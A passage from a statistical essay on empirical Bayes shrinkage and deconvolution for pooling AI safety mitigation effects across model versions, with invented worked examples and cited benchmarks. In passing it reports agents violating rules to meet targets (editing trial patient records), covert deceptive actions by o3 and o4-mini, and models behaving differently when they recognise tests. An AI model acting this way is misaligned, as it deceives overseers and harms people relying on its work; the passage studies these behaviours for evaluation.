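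When noise levels differ, the usual estimates of m and t do not generally minimise total squared error, even in a large collection. Kou and Yang (2015) prove this for maximum likelihood and the method of moments in *Optimal shrinkage estimation in heteroscedastic hierarchical linear models*. Both methods choose m and t to describe the spread of the results. Kou and Yang instead estimate the total error that each choice of m and t would produce and pick the choice with the smallest. Their proof is for collections that grow without limit, and they warn against fitting too much this way when there are few results.

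### How little eight results say about t

All the shrunken estimates depend on t, and reasonable methods give different values for it. The table below shows four estimates of t from the same eight results. Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to underestimate t because it doesn't account for m also being an estimate. Restricted maximum likelihood corrects for this. The unweighted method of moments, which Ganong and colleagues present as the simplest option, subtracts the average squared standard error from the average squared distance to the plain mean.

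| Method | t² | t, points | Mean m | Version A | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | 7.7 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| DerSimonian–Laird | 9.7 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Unweighted moments | 20.6 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The unweighted estimate is the largest because it gives the noisy results on C and E as much weight as the precise ones. In the bottom row, the estimate for C matches the one for A. If t were 5 points, C's estimate would again be higher than A's, at 11.1 versus 10.8.

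The likelihood is nearly flat over this range. The eight results are 83% as probable with t = 0 as with the best-fitting value of 2.0, and 87% as probable with t = 3.1. Even with t = 6, they are 28% as probable.

Veroniki and colleagues list 16 estimators of t² and report that, in simulations, these estimates are particularly inaccurate when there are few studies. They recommend publishing an interval for t². The Q-profile method, one of the two they prefer, recalculates Q with weights 1/(sᵢ² + t²) for every possible t² and keeps the values of t² that give a plausible Q. With eight results, Q should fall between 1.69 and 16.01 in 95% of cases. At t² = 0, Q is 13.64, which is within that range, so the interval starts at zero. Q falls to 1.69 when t² reaches about 160, so the 95% interval for t is 0 to 12.6 points. Across that interval, C's shrunken estimate rises from 6.4 to 16.7.

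Doubling the number of studies would still leave the between-study variance, t², uncertain. In a meta-analysis of 17 trials described in *Quantifying, displaying and accounting for heterogeneity in the meta-analysis of RCTs*, the estimate of t² was 0.024, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.147. In *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q‐statistic*, van Aert, van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019) note that such intervals would be exact if the assumptions of the two-level model held, but that real data usually violate them.

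More data does not always make the methods agree. Ganong and colleagues reanalysed 75 estimates of how much poor households' monthly consumption rises for each dollar of cash they receive. The unweighted moment method gave a t of zero, while maximum likelihood gave 2 cents, with a mean effect of 3 cents. A few very noisy estimates caused the disagreement.

An estimate of t = 0 is a particular problem for shrinkage. Ganong and colleagues got this estimate in two of their three small examples, including one on the effect of paid family leave on mothers' earnings. The four earlier estimates in that example ranged from -5.6% to 10.2%, but their standard errors were large enough to explain the whole spread. Taken literally, t = 0 means that every study has the same true effect, so the rule gives them all the same estimate. The posterior variance is then zero apart from the uncertainty in m, which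 implies more confidence than four noisy studies can justify.

For the mean of G, the standard formula gives an interval of 7.20 plus or minus 1.96 × 1.67, or 3.9 to 10.5. Mathur (2025), in *Meta-analysis with Jeffreys priors*, explains that such intervals are too narrow in small collections because they treat t as known. The Hartung–Knapp method, a common correction, rescales the standard error and uses the wider Student's t distribution, which gives 2.8 to 11.6. For version C, plugging m and t into the posterior variance gives a standard deviation of 2.9 and an interval from 3.2 to 14.6. That is much narrower than the raw interval of about 4 to 36, but it also treats m and t as known.

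### Putting a prior on t

A fully Bayesian model treats m and t as unknown and gives each a prior. It averages the shrunken estimates over all possible values of t, giving more weight to values that fit both the data and the prior. Empirical Bayes instead uses a single value of t as if it were the true one.

For the invented data, suppose every value of m is equally plausible beforehand, and t has a half-normal prior (a bell curve cut off at zero) with a scale of 5 points. This prior gives t a 95% chance of being below about 10. After the eight results, t has a median of 2.8 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.7. Version C's estimate is still 8.9, but its interval widens from 3.2 to 14.6 to between 3.0 and 18.5. Almost all the widening is at the top, because if the versions differ more than the point estimate of t implies, we should trust C's high result more.

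However, the estimates depend on the prior for t. If every value of t is equally plausible beforehand, C's estimate rises to 9.9, with an interval from about 3 to 22. That puts C slightly ahead of A, whose estimate is 9.7. An analyst with eight results should therefore report the answer under more than one prior, and shouldn't rely heavily on the ranking of A and C.

The Bayesian intervals are also more reliable in some cases. Mathur ran a large simulation study of two versions of the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives the same answer whether the analyst works with t or t². In small collections of studies with yes-or-no outcomes, one version often gave narrower intervals for the mean than conventional methods did, and these intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. The conventional methods were better for continuous outcomes, and no method gave the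 best estimates of t at every value of t. Safety evaluations that count unsafe answers resemble the yes-or-no case, which is some reason to prefer the Bayesian approach for them.

Small collections are normal in medicine too. Mathur cites a median of three studies per meta-analysis in the Cochrane Database, the main collection of systematic reviews of health care. With three studies, the result can depend heavily on the choice of prior for t, or of a method that avoids using a prior.

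### Online experiments

Large internet companies have many more results to combine. They test changes to their websites by showing the new version to a random group of users, and *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation* (Ignatiadis and Wager, 2019) mentions technology firms with records of thousands of such experiments. With that many results, t can be estimated precisely. If every experiment has a standard error equal to t, an estimate of t² from eight experiments has a standard error about as large as t². With 2,000 experiments, the standard error of the estimate is about 6% of t², and empirical Bayes differs little from a full Bayesian model. The companies also have the results of their failed experiments, so they don't have to estimate G from successes alone.

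Guo, McQueen and Richardson (2020), in *Empirical Bayes for Large-Scale Randomized Experiments*, developed a method for this setting in work connected with Amazon. They observe that companies often run a separate significance test on each experiment, which ignores evidence from the other experiments about how large an effect to expect. They estimate G from past experiments and use it as the prior for each new one. The company should then launch a change if its posterior mean effect exceeds the cost of making it.

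Shrinkage can reverse a decision based on statistical significance. Suppose the invented mitigation is worth using only if it reduces unsafe behaviour by at least 6 points. Version B's result is statistically significant, but its shrunken estimate of 4.9 points is too low. Version H meets the threshold with a shrunken estimate of 7.9 points.

Guo and colleagues prove that the resulting probabilities are calibrated if the prior is the true distribution of effects. For example, of the changes that the method gives a 40% chance of being harmful, 40% are harmful. The proof depends on comparable effects, so they require every experiment to measure the same outcome in the same unit over the same length of time. Others who applied empirical Bayes to online experiments allowed for more extreme effects than a normal distribution does, or for a group of changes with no effect.

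With thousands of results, researchers can also shrink each one towards a prediction based on its own features, which is a better target than the overall mean. Ignatiadis and Wager give the example of film ratings. An average rating from 50,000 viewers hardly needs correcting, but one from fewer than 20 does, and it is best pulled towards the rating predicted from the film's genre, length and cast. Their method uses part of the data to learn how to make these predictions and the rest to estimate how far the true values differ from them. It improves on both the raw results and the predictions, even under much weaker assumptions than those of the normal model. A safety researcher could in principle do the same with a model's size or training method, but eight results are too few to learn much about how these features change the effect.

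## Can results from different model versions be pooled?

Each shrunken estimate in the invented example borrows from results on other versions, which is reasonable only if the true effects are exchangeable. In exact terms, the analyst's joint prior probability for the effects must stay the same however the version labels are shuffled:

> p(θ_A, θ_B, θ_C, …) = p(θ_B, θ_A, θ_C, …), and likewise for every other order

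Exchangeable effects can still differ widely. Exchangeability fails when the analyst knows something that distinguishes some versions from others, for example that the mitigation should work better on recent versions, or that two versions share most of their training and so probably respond alike. The two-level model satisfies exchangeability by drawing every effect independently from the same distribution G. An analyst with relevant knowledge about the versions can build it into the model and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable.

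### How successive versions differ

Developers usually reuse data and methods from one version to the next, so versions in the same family tend to be similar. *OpenGameEval* (2026) covers 13 models on 84 programming tasks in a game engine, and estimates that 79% of the variance in ability lies between provider families and the rest between versions within a family. This estimate is rough and concerns capability rather than safety. Members of a family can also respond very differently to the same prompt. *History Anchors* (2026) added a sentence to the system prompt asking models to stay consistent with earlier unsafe behaviour. This raised the rate of unsafe actions by 98 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91 on Opus 4.7, but only 14 on Haiku 4.5. Although this sentence provoked unsafe behaviour, the effects of a protective sentence might be just as uneven.

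Safety training also changes between versions. As failure rates fall, a mitigation has less room to reduce them, so its effect in percentage points will tend to shrink. Anthropic's browser safeguards, for example, had less room to reduce failures on Opus 4.5.

Sometimes evaluators can't tell which version of a model they tested. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models without changing their names, and cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Such results may look like repeated measurements of one true effect even though they come from different models.

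A model's reasoning setting can also affect its results. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the share rose. An evaluator therefore needs to record the reasoning setting along with the version.

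Newer versions may also be better at recognising tests. Kaplan cites evidence that this ability grows with model size. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' awareness of being tested and found that the size and direction of the change in safety behaviour varied between models. Recognition can bias the estimated effect of a mitigation in either direction. The effect looks too small if a model already behaves well because it recognises the test, since the mitigation then has little to improve. It looks too large if the mitigation itself makes the model more likely to recognise tests. The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed, however. Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

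### Nine upgrades on the same 40 scenarios

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2025) measured how much behaviour changes between earlier and later versions of a model on the same test. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives an AI agent 40 simulated work tasks in which a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. Only 30 qualify, but the agent can edit the records of the other 25. Each task has two wordings, one ordering the agent to reach the target and one only stating it, so each model completes up to 80 runs. A panel of language models scores every run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as a violation.

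The researchers ran the same tasks on older and newer models from nine product families. In this table, a positive change means more violations, whereas a positive mitigation effect means fewer.

| Family | Versions | Old rate | New rate | Change, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | 11.3 to 34.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | 4.9 to 26.2 |
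| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | -11.8 to 21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | -11.2 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | -1.3 | -3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | -5.4 | -20.0 to 9.3 |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | -6.6 | -15.0 to 1.8 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | -6.7 | -22.3 to 9.6 |
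| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | -11.8 | -26.0 to 2.3 |

The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five, but only the intervals for Grok and GPT exclude zero. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the 40 scenarios and comparing both versions on the same resampled set. Grok's rise is almost four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be a chance result of comparing nine pairs. The average severity score fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, with intervals that exclude zero, but the evidence that their violation rates fell is weak.

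The interval widths give approximate standard errors, so we can pool the nine changes as we did the eight invented results. The DerSimonian–Laird method estimates that t, the standard deviation of the true changes, is about 7.6 points. The mean change is a rise of 1.5 points, with an interval from -4.9 to 7.9. Shrinkage reduces Grok's rise from 22.8 to about 14.7 points and GPT's from 14.9 to about 10.4.

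These figures assume that the nine upgrades are exchangeable, although some span more development than others and two come from Qwen. They also assume independent errors, although every pair faced the same scenarios and judges. Claude Opus's violation rate started at 1.3% and could hardly fall, so its change has a standard error of only about 1 point. If the method assumed that all nine true changes were equal, Claude Opus would get 83% of the weight. The shrunken figure is appropriate for deciding whether to deploy Grok 4.20 only if the person deciding would have expected Grok's upgrade to resemble the others before seeing the results.

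None of the nine changes measures the effect of a mitigation, because a new version can differ from the old one in size, data, abilities and safety training at once. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot support causal claims about training interventions. Their results do show that the failure rate a mitigation is meant to reduce can change by 15 or 20 points between versions.

### The same mitigation on different models

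Some studies test one mitigation on several models. For the Shanghai AI Laboratory report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added the same safety reminder to the prompts of ten models acting as agents. The reminder told them to treat downloaded code, and tools they had made or reused, as potentially unsafe. In one test, with 371 cases, agents looking for software on the code-sharing site GitHub came across repositories containing malicious code, and failed if they used the code instead of refusing. In another test, with 25 cases, agents could reuse a tool they had made earlier, but doing so was unsafe in the new task.

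| Model | Malicious code: failures before | Failures after | Reduction, points | Tool reuse: reduction, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.0% | 2.7% | 92.3 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 3.1% | 83.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 20.8% | 62.9 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 93.3% | 60.3% | 33.0 | 12 |
| Qwen3-max | 94.1% | 64.5% | 29.6 | 8 |
| Grok-4 | 94.4% | 70.0% | 24.5 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 4 |
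| Doubao-seed-1-8 | 88.4% | 83.0% | 5.3 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 88.2% | 86.8% | 1.4 | -12 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.0% | 89.2% | -0.2 | 8 |

On the malicious-code test, the reminder nearly eliminated failures in two models and did almost nothing in three. If the cases are independent, each reduction has a standard error of about 3 points or less, while the true effects have a standard deviation of about 33 points across models. Pooling the results through shrinkage would therefore move each estimate at most 1% of the way toward the mean. The average reduction is 35 points, but the effect on an eleventh model could be anything from none to almost complete protection.

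The tool-reuse results are much noisier. Kimi's 12-point increase in failures is three cases out of 25, with a standard error of about 14 points, so it may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 83 points on one test and not at all on the other, so a model's response to a reminder in one setting is a poor predictor of its response in another.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents learned from records of past successes, such as unauthorised refunds that had earned good feedback. In sales tasks, a safety prompt cut GPT-5.2's failure rate from 100% to zero and left Qwen3-max's at 100%, while the rates for Kimi-K2 and Seed-OSS rose from 80% to 100%. The experiment had 40 cases over four domains, apparently ten in each, so each rise amounts to two cases and is weak evidence that the prompt backfired. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max is far too large to be chance.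 In customer-service tasks, the same prompt left GPT-5.2's failure rate at 100%.

These comparisons are mostly between developers. Effects may be more similar across a single developer's models. Anthropic's improved browser safeguards had almost the same effect on Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against covert actions before acting. Covert actions meant deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Their rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

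The training lowered the failure rate by 12.6 percentage points in one model and 8.4 in the other, but the effects were almost identical as ratios, since both rates fell to about a thirtieth of their starting level. Exchangeability can therefore be more plausible on one scale than another. When failure rates start at very different levels, an analyst may do better to pool the logarithms of the ratios and convert the result back to percentage points for each version.

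Ratios can also differ between models. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports tests of a method that adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs. On one test set, the number of unsafe outputs fell by 18.3%, 39.8% and 48.0% in three open models.

The agreement between o3 and o4-mini may also come partly from a shared bias. OpenAI found that both models recognised tests more often after the training, and that removing this recognition from their written reasoning made covert actions more frequent. Test recognition may explain part of the reduction in covert actions in both models. On a separate test of conversations resembling ordinary use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand why this reduction was smaller, and names test recognition as one possible factor.

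### Building known differences into the model

Each of the following models replaces full exchangeability with a weaker assumption. To illustrate them numerically, suppose the letters A to H in the invented data follow release order, with A–D in one family and E–H in another. The calculations keep t at 3.1 points.

When versions come in families, the true effect splits into an overall mean m, a family effect f and a version effect v:

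> θ = m + f + v, with f ~ N(0, t_F²) and v ~ N(0, t_V²)

This assumes that families are exchangeable with one another and that versions are exchangeable within a family. Each version's estimate moves towards its family mean, and each family mean moves towards m. Two versions of one family then have correlated effects, with correlation r = t_F²/(t_F² + t_V²). Even without test noise, k versions of a family say only as much about m as

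> k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

unrelated models. If mitigation effects clustered as strongly as the abilities in *OpenGameEval*, r would be 0.79, and four versions of one family would be worth about 1.2 unrelated models.

Estimating t_F requires several families, and estimating t_V requires more than one version in at least some of them. The two invented families have mean effects of 8.2 and 6.1 points. The difference of 2.1 has a standard error of 3.4, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether families differ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a fuller model of this kind to 29,923 observations, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks.

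If effects change steadily with release date or capability, the analyst can shrink each result towards a fitted line instead of a single mean. The shrinkage rule stays the same, except that each version has its own target in place of m. With x for the date or capability score,

> target for version i = β₀ + β₁xᵢ

and t is now the spread of true effects around the line. Fay and Herriot introduced this linear version in 1979 for estimates about small groups of people in census data. Ignatiadis and Wager show what it costs to fit the line. In large collections with equal noise, using d coefficients with n results adds to the expected squared error of each estimate an amount roughly proportional to

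> [s²/(s² + t²)]² × (s² + t²) × d/n

For a result with version A's standard error, this comes to about 0.5 for each coefficient when n is 8, compared with an error variance of 4.7 if the line were known exactly. The trend has to explain enough of the differences between versions to outweigh that added error. Because Ignatiadis and Wager estimate t² from results left out when fitting the line, a badly estimated line gives a larger t², and the rule then relies on the line less.

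In the invented data, the fitted effect falls by 0.3 points per release, with an interval from a fall of 1.6 to a rise of 1.1, so we can't tell whether the mitigation is wearing off. For a ninth version, the fitted line predicts an effect of 5.9 points with a standard error of 3.6, while the plain mean is 7.2 with a standard error of 1.7. These standard errors cover only uncertainty about the expected effect, not how far the ninth version might depart from it. Estimating a trend requires many releases spread over a wide range of dates or capabilities. Even a well-estimated trend would not show whether later effects changed because the mitigation worked differently or because the models had become better at spotting tests.

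A further possibility is that effects wander without a steady direction, so that each version mostly resembles its neighbours. A simple model makes the correlation between two versions fall with the number of releases between them:

> covariance of θᵢ and θⱼ = t² × r^|i − j|

Here r is the correlation between adjacent versions. If T is the table of these covariances and S has the squared standard errors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, all eight estimates come from one formula:

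> estimates = m + T(T + S)⁻¹(y − m)

With r = 0, this is the ordinary shrinkage rule, and version C's estimate is 8.9 points. With r = 0.8, the estimate falls to 6.8, because C's neighbours B and D had precise results of only 4 and 7. We can't tell from eight noisy results whether r is nearer 0 or 0.8. That would take a long run of consecutive versions, all tested in the same way and precisely enough to distinguish real changes from noise.

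Down-weighting old versions is a cruder approach. The analyst multiplies each result's weight by a factor that shrinks with its age a, counted in releases:

> m = Σ λ^aᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σ λ^aᵢ wᵢ, where λ is between 0 and 1

If the weight halves every two releases, the mean of the invented results changes only from 7.2 to 7.0, but its standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.1. Whether the lost precision is worth accepting depends on how fast effects change. An analyst with a long record could choose the λ that would have best predicted each past release from the ones before it. With a short record, λ is a guess, so the analyst should report results for more than one value.

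### When to keep results apart

No adjustment helps if the results measure different things. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and declined to calculate a pooled effect because the benchmarks, threat models and judges varied too much. They recommend version-locked panels, which would follow identified model versions over time.

An analyst should also leave out a version if they have strong reason to expect it to respond differently to the mitigation and too little data to model the difference. A new kind of safety training could be such a reason. The analyst has to decide this before seeing the results, because dropping a version for an odd result is another form of selection.

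When effects vary as widely as they did on the malicious-code test, even a small direct test is more informative for a developer than the pooled results. Testing 50 cases with the reminder and 50 without would give a standard error of at most 10 points. With a standard deviation of 33 points in the true effects, shrinking the new result toward the pooled mean would preserve at least 92% of its distance from that mean.

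## How can the distribution of true effects be recovered?

A regulator who asks on what share of model versions a mitigation achieves less than 5 points is asking about the shape of G. Suppose the pool is sound, so that the versions are comparable and the errors are independent, normal and of known size. If every study has the same standard error s, the density of the estimates is

> f(y) = ∫ φ_s(y − θ) dG(θ)

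where φ_s is a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. This formula is a convolution. It replaces each true effect with a normal curve and adds the curves up, so the estimates are always more spread out than the effects:

> variance of the estimates = variance of the true effects + s²

Guo and colleagues show that f changes with the noise variance exactly as temperature changes with time under the heat equation. As the noise grows, peaks flatten and merge, and no new ones appear. Deconvolution reverses this process, like using the temperature along a metal rod to work out where someone heated it earlier.

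### Why removing the noise is unstable

Any distribution can be described as a sum of waves of different lengths. Noise hardly affects the long waves, which carry the broad shape of G, but it nearly erases the short ones, which carry the detail. It multiplies the height of a wave of length L by

> exp(−2π²s²/L²)

With a standard error of 4 points, noise reduces a wave 16 points long to 29% of its height and a wave 8 points long to 0.7%. To recover G, the analyst has to multiply the 8-point wave in the estimates by about 140. But with 50 results, chance alone produces waves of around 14% of the maximum height at every length, so the analyst also multiplies the 8-point chance wave by about 140.

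A wave is visible only if what is left of it exceeds this chance level of 1/√n, where n is the number of results. That sets a rough limit on the detail one can see in G without assuming anything about its shape:

> shortest visible wave ≈ 2πs/√(log n)

For a standard error of 4 points, this is 12.7 points with 50 results and still 8.6 points with 5,000. Halving the 12.7 points would take 6.25 million results. Quadrupling the prompts in each of the 50 evaluations would also halve it, because that halves s.

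Normal noise makes G especially hard to recover. *Density Deconvolution with Non-Standard Error Distributions* (2021) distinguishes noise that damps short waves at a polynomial rate from "super-smooth" noise, which damps them exponentially. Normal noise is super-smooth, so for many features of G even the best possible method has an estimation error that falls only as a power of log n. If the error falls as 1/log n, halving it requires going from 50 results to 2,500. The error of an average falls as 1/√n, so 200 results would be enough.

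In practice, very different distributions of effects can produce almost the same estimates. Suppose one mitigation has normally distributed effects with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 4, while another reduces unsafe behaviour by 4 points on half the versions and by 12 on the other half. The effect is below 5 points on 23% of versions for the first mitigation and 50% for the second. But if every evaluation has a standard error of 4 points, the share of estimates below any given value differs between the two by at most 2.2 percentage points, or about one result in 50. Even a test designed to distinguish only these two distributions would need about 340 results to detect the second one 80% of the time.

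### Five ways to estimate G

Most methods look for the G that makes the observed estimates most probable. They maximise

> Σᵢ log ∫ φ_sᵢ(yᵢ − θ) dG(θ)

and differ in which shapes of G they allow. Each result enters with its own standard error sᵢ, so varying noise levels are no obstacle as long as the true effects are unrelated to the standard errors.

Normal mixtures are the smallest step up from the single normal curve behind the shrinkage rule. The analyst assumes that G consists of a few normal components, with weights p_k, means m_k and variances t_k². Noise simply adds to each variance, so the estimate yᵢ follows

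> Σ_k p_k N(m_k, t_k² + sᵢ²)

The usual way to fit this mixture is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between calculating the probability that each result came from each component and re-estimating the components with those probabilities as weights. Guo and colleagues warn that EM can settle on a solution that is only locally the best. It can also be very slow when there are too many components. Fitting is easier if all the components share a centre and the analyst lists the possible variances in advance, because then only the components' weights are unknown.

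Nonparametric maximum likelihood, which Kiefer and Wolfowitz proposed in 1956, assumes nothing about the shape. The software lays a fine grid of possible effects μ_k over the range of the data and finds the weights π_k, all non-negative and summing to one, that maximise

> Σᵢ log Σ_k π_k φ_sᵢ(yᵢ − μ_k)

This problem is convex, so every local maximum is a global maximum. *Deconvolution, convex optimization, non-parametric empirical Bayes and treatment of non-response* (Greenshtein and Itskov, 2014) solves a close approximation by quadratic programming, which can handle tens of thousands of results, a scale at which EM is impractical.

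The solution puts all its weight on a few values, however fine the grid is. For the eight invented results, it puts 66% of the weight at 5.2 points and 34% at 11.7. The method produces a few separate values even when the true effects vary smoothly, so these two values don't show that the mitigation works in two distinct ways. *ebnm* (2021), which describes a software package for these models, gives this tendency as one reason to prefer methods that impose some smoothness.

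Efron (2014), in *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation*, gets smoothness from an exponential family. The density of G takes the form

> g(θ) = exp(α₁Q₁(θ) + … + α_dQ_d(θ) − c)

Here the Q's are a few fixed smooth curves, usually splines, and c makes the total probability one. The method estimates the coefficients α by maximum likelihood, and assumes that G is smooth and simple enough for d curves to describe. According to *ebnm*, it can come closer to the truth than nonparametric maximum likelihood when G really is smooth. If many effects were bunched at one value, the estimate would spread them over nearby values.

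Stephens, a statistical geneticist, assumes instead that G has a single peak, usually at zero. Su, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Deconvolution of a Symmetric Unimodal Density*, explain why this is convenient: any symmetric single-peaked distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions centred on the peak. The noise turns a uniform distribution from −a to a into

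> [Φ((y + a)/s) − Φ((y − a)/s)] / 2a

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The software can therefore fix a list of widths and estimate only the weights. Su and colleagues had genetic studies in mind, where most variants have almost no effect and a few have large ones. In their simulations, using the known shape recovered G much better than a general method that ignored it. A peak at zero is harder to justify for safety mitigations, which developers choose because they expect them to work, so the analyst should let the data determine where the peak is.

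Fourier methods reverse the damping directly. They divide each wave in the estimates by the factor by which noise shrank it, and discard waves shorter than some cutoff. Discarding them assumes that G has little fine detail. These estimators achieve the best possible rates in large samples, but Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, note that they haven't performed particularly well in samples of realistic size. Guo and colleagues instead choose the coefficients of a Fourier series by maximum likelihood, which avoids the division and accounts for each experiment's own standard error.

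### 23,747 medical trials

The most useful worked example comes from medicine. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) took one result from each of 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database and divided it by its standard error. This gives the noise a standard deviation of 1 in every trial, and it means they recovered the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios rather than of effects in medical units.

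They fitted the z-scores with a mixture of normal curves, all centred on zero, and found that using more than four curves made no visible difference. They then deconvolved the mixture by subtracting 1 from each curve's variance. The second curve, for example, has a standard deviation of 1.71 and so a variance of 2.92. Subtracting 1 leaves a variance of 1.92, which is a standard deviation of about 1.38.

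| Component | Share of trials | Standard deviation of z-scores | Standard deviation of signal-to-noise ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32% | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| Second | 31% | 1.71 | 1.38 |
| Third | 30% | 2.40 | 2.18 |
| Fourth | 7% | 5.65 | 5.56 |

The median signal-to-noise ratio, ignoring sign, is 0.84. A trial's power, its chance of reaching statistical significance given its true effect, depends only on this ratio. The median trial in the database therefore had a power of 13%, and about 88% of trials had less than the 80% that trial designers usually aim for. As van Zwet and colleagues point out, low power doesn't mean that most trials were badly planned. Designers calculate the sample size for an effect that would matter to patients, and many treatments turn out to have a smaller one.

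They also calculated how much the trials exaggerate true effects. The median exaggeration ratio is about 1.7 for a result that is just significant (z = 1.96). The corresponding shrinkage estimate is the standard error multiplied by the average signal-to-noise ratio among trials with the same z-score. With the four components in the table, the shrinkage estimate for a just-significant trial is about 63% of the original estimate.

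van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, applied the same four-component method to 16 collections of results from medicine, economics, psychology and other fields, with an added correction for missing weak results. In the newer Cochrane data, a just-significant result has a 90% chance of having the right sign but only a 30% chance of being significant again in an exact repeat. The other collections are similar, with chances of 85% to 97% for the sign and 30% to 44% for the repeat.

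Centring the components on zero suits medical trials because the sign of an effect often depends on an arbitrary choice of which treatment to subtract from the other. It would not suit mitigation effects, where a positive number always means less unsafe behaviour and the average is probably above zero.

### What the data can and cannot show about G

The mean and variance of G, which shrinkage also requires, are comparatively easy to estimate. If the standard error and the standard deviation of true effects were both 4 points, then 50 results would give the mean to within about 1.6 points and a 95% interval for the standard deviation of about 1.8 to 5.4. With 500 results, that interval would narrow to about 3.5 to 4.5.

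Average power is easier still, because it is the expected share of studies that reach significance. In the Cochrane trials it is 28%, and an analyst could have got nearly the same number by counting z-scores beyond 1.96. The median power of 13% does depend on the deconvolution. (Counting works only if weak results are as likely to be in the collection as strong ones.)

Shrunken estimates of individual effects are also fairly insensitive to the details of G. The reason is a formula by the statistician Maurice Tweedie:

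> posterior mean = y + s² × (slope of log f at y)

The formula contains only the density of the estimates, which the analyst can observe, so it doesn't require the fine detail of G that noise has erased. This makes shrinking the estimates much easier than recovering G. *Normal approximations in nonparametric empirical Bayes* (Chen, Deb and Ignatiadis, 2026) proves that the squared excess error from shrinking with an estimated G instead of the true one falls at a rate close to 1/n. Its bound on the error in G itself, measured by how far the estimated effects would have to move to match the true distribution, falls only as 1/√(log n). The results hold approximately when the errors are not exactly normal, and G can still be recovered in the limit if the errors are weakly correlated. If all the studies share the same error, G can't be recovered from any number of them.

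The table illustrates the contrast between averages and shape with five versions of G that fit the eight invented results. Its last column shows how probable the data are under each version, as a percentage of their probability under the best-fitting G of any shape.

| Assumed G | Mean | Standard deviation | Versions below 5 points | Versions made worse | Estimate for version C | Relative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
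| Same effect everywhere | 6.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 6.4 | 48% |
| Normal, maximum likelihood | 6.9 | 2.0 | 17% | under 0.1% | 7.6 | 57% |
| Normal, DerSimonian–Laird | 7.2 | 3.1 | 24% | 1% | 8.9 | 50% |
| Normal, unweighted moments | 7.5 | 4.5 | 29% | 5% | 10.6 | 31% |
| Two points, nonparametric | 7.4 | 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 9.2 | 100% |

The two-point distribution has nearly the same mean and standard deviation as the DerSimonian–Laird normal, and the two give shrunken estimates within 1.2 points of each other for all eight versions. But the normal puts 24% of versions below 5 points, while the two-point distribution puts none there. If the regulator's threshold were 5.5 points instead of 5, the two-point share would be 66%. The data give little basis for choosing between the distributions, because no shape of G makes the data more than about twice as probable as they would be if every version had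 the same effect.

Counting the raw or shrunken estimates below 5 points would not solve the problem, because neither set has the same spread as G. Greenshtein and Itskov give an example of the resulting bias. Every true value θ is 1, but the analyst knows only that θ is at least 0.5 and wants the average of 1/θ. Estimating each value separately and averaging the reciprocals gives 1.19 however many results there are, while nonparametric maximum likelihood converges to the correct answer of 1.

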